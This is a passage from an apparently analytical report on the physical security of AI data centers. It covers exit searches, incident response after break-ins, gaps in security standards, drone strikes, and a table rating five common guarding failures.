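A metal detector sensitive enough to find a card will also react to belt buckles. If 200 people leave twice a day and one exit in ten sets it off, the guards will get 40 nuisance alarms a day, nearly all from colleagues they know. They will soon be tempted to wave people through, much as the guards at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa did with a man who didn't match his photograph.

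Searching people on the way in also helps, because it can stop someone from planting a device or bringing in an empty card. A site can reduce the work by keeping phones and other personal electronics in lockers outside the hall. Builders carry too many tools to search thoroughly, so they need a route that never passes through a live hall.

Broken drives need particular care because hardware fails so often that a technician carrying one out looks normal. The simplest rule is that no drive leaves the hall intact. Staff destroy failed drives there, with two people present, and check off the serial numbers. An auditor can compare the count of drives installed with the counts in use and destroyed, and can test the guards by sending a volunteer out with a hidden card.

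### After an unexplained entry

After an unexplained door alarm or a fresh hole in a fence, the owner of an AI compute site should find out whether an intruder could have reached live machines. If so, the owner should treat the entry as a possible compromise even if nothing is missing, since the intruder may have copied data or left a device behind. Staff will naturally look for missing equipment first, but that check can miss both. A copper theft calls for less effort if the building is an empty shell with no servers and no way into the next building.

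After a break-in, staff would need to save the camera footage and access records, count the drives, look for unfamiliar devices, inspect any machines the intruder could have touched and replace any encryption keys he might have obtained. They might also have to stop the machines. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time makes such decisions harder. It recommends that operators prepare plans for specific events, including the theft of weights. Each plan should name someone who can shut down a hall at night without asking the people whose deadlines depend on its machines.

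Old footage matters because a theft may not be discovered for months. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* tells operators to keep camera footage and access records for 90 days. That is a reasonable minimum for ordinary incidents, but if an owner learns after six months that a rival has its model, the recordings from the night of the theft will be gone. Keeping footage of the server hall for a year or more would cost little compared with the machines in it.

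### What existing standards would catch

In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the needs of data centers that train leading AI models. The standards included SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls; ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard; and SOC 2, an audit report common among cloud companies. To simplify the comparison, the foundation assumed a site with one owner and one tenant.

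The Foundation's main finding was that the most common standards were not designed for AI training. It thought many of their controls were still essential, but operators have to either treat an AI site like any other data center or improvise their own rules. Most of the gaps it lists concern computing. For example, the standards do too little to protect checkpoints, the portable copies of a model that a company saves during training so that it can restart after a failure. On physical security, the Foundation says that building systems matter more when the attacker is a state, and that data center standards rarely do enough about signals leaking from equipment.

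The Foundation's summary does not discuss ignored alarms, late repairs or slow guards, so it does not show whether the standards would catch the five patterns. SP 800-53 is a fair test of this because the Foundation suggests starting from the strictest general set of controls in SP 800-53. The judgements in the last column are inferences from what those controls and the rest of the catalogue cover.

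| Pattern | What SP 800-53 covers | Would an audit catch the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms discounted | Intrusion alarms, cameras and reviews of access records | Only if the auditor looks at how operators handled individual alarms |
| Repairs left undone | Maintenance support within a period the operator chooses | Partly; the operator may choose a long period or leave cameras off the list |
| Savings and weak oversight | Independent assessments and monitoring of suppliers | Partly, and probably better than the other four |
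| Intruders thought harmless | Badges, escorts and visitor records | Probably not, because a guard can follow the paperwork and still trust the wrong person |
| Slow response | A response plan and tests of it | Not if the tests cover only hacking |

Searching for data at the exit is optional in NIST's catalogue, and even the strictest general set of controls omits it. NIST also points out that traditional audits are snapshots, so a site can pass in March and have a broken camera from April onwards. NIST's draft on AI data centers leaves the fence, the building and the staff to a separate project. The SL5 draft from Thiergart and colleagues covers buildings and staff, but no company has to follow it.

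Governments may eventually require more. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for federal minimum standards for physical security and cybersecurity at AI data centers. But Bloomberg Government reported in April 2026 that the Trump administration had given no sign of wanting new security rules specifically for data centers.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the taskforce wants American AI companies to be able to switch to the top security level within three to six months of deciding to. Companies can install stronger doors in advance, but good security habits take time to build and have to be kept up. After the regulator's order in April 2021, the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant needed more than two and a half years to satisfy inspectors, even though it had already repaired the detectors. Companies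 that want to be able to raise security quickly if the danger grows should start testing their operators and guards now.

### Drones

Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, reports that in March 2026 Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from firefighting did further harm. The Intercept (2026) called this the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history, and others have followed. Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, also covers attacks in Russia and Ukraine, and DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reports a drone strike on a Yandex site in Vladimir.

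The inquiries into break-ins offer little help against drones and missiles. Chan notes that a data center's guards, fences, cameras and alarms are meant to keep out intruders, not missiles. A drone crosses the fence in about a second, so even a site with perfect guards and working cameras would have suffered much the same damage. The closest case is the 2013 shooting at Metcalf, where the damage also began too soon for any response to prevent it. Camp Bastion and Manda Bay were military attacks, but the attackers came on foot.

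Drones also affect the choice of how many sites should hold copies of a model. Running it at 20 sites gives a thief 20 places to steal it from, but prevents one strike from destroying the service. Mike Chapple, an information technology professor, told Chan that Amazon can generally lose one data center without much effect, though losing several close together could be serious. A company worried about both theft and war has to compromise, perhaps by using a few well-guarded sites far apart.

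The five patterns could matter again after a strike. Firefighters and repair crews would be coming and going through broken walls, the alarms might not work, and there could be drives in the rubble. The site would be much easier for a thief to enter, and guards would have good reason to take him for a rescue worker. The owner should plan to post guards around the ruins and account for every drive.

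### A verdict on each pattern

The confidence levels below describe how likely each pattern is to appear at many AI compute sites. Confidence that any of these patterns will lead to a theft of weights has to be low, because no such theft by break-in is publicly known.

| Pattern | Verdict | Confidence | Best single check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff discount alarms | Applies, mostly while building work continues; alarms inside a finished server hall should be more reliable | High during construction, medium afterwards | Sample old alarms and ask what the operator looked at |
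| Broken equipment stays broken | Applies in a different form, as security equipment that is unfinished when the site opens | Medium | List everything broken, switched off or unfinished, with dates |
| Managers run security down to save money and trust reassuring reports | Weak oversight applies where several companies share a site; the evidence for damaging cuts is thin | Medium for oversight, low for cuts | Ask each company who repairs one particular camera |
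| Guards take intruders for harmless people | Applies, and people who look like contractors are a greater risk to weights than protesters | Medium to high | Send in a stranger in a hard hat |
| The response builds too slowly | Applies where guards depend on the police; worst for sabotage and planted devices | Medium to high | Time a real response at night |
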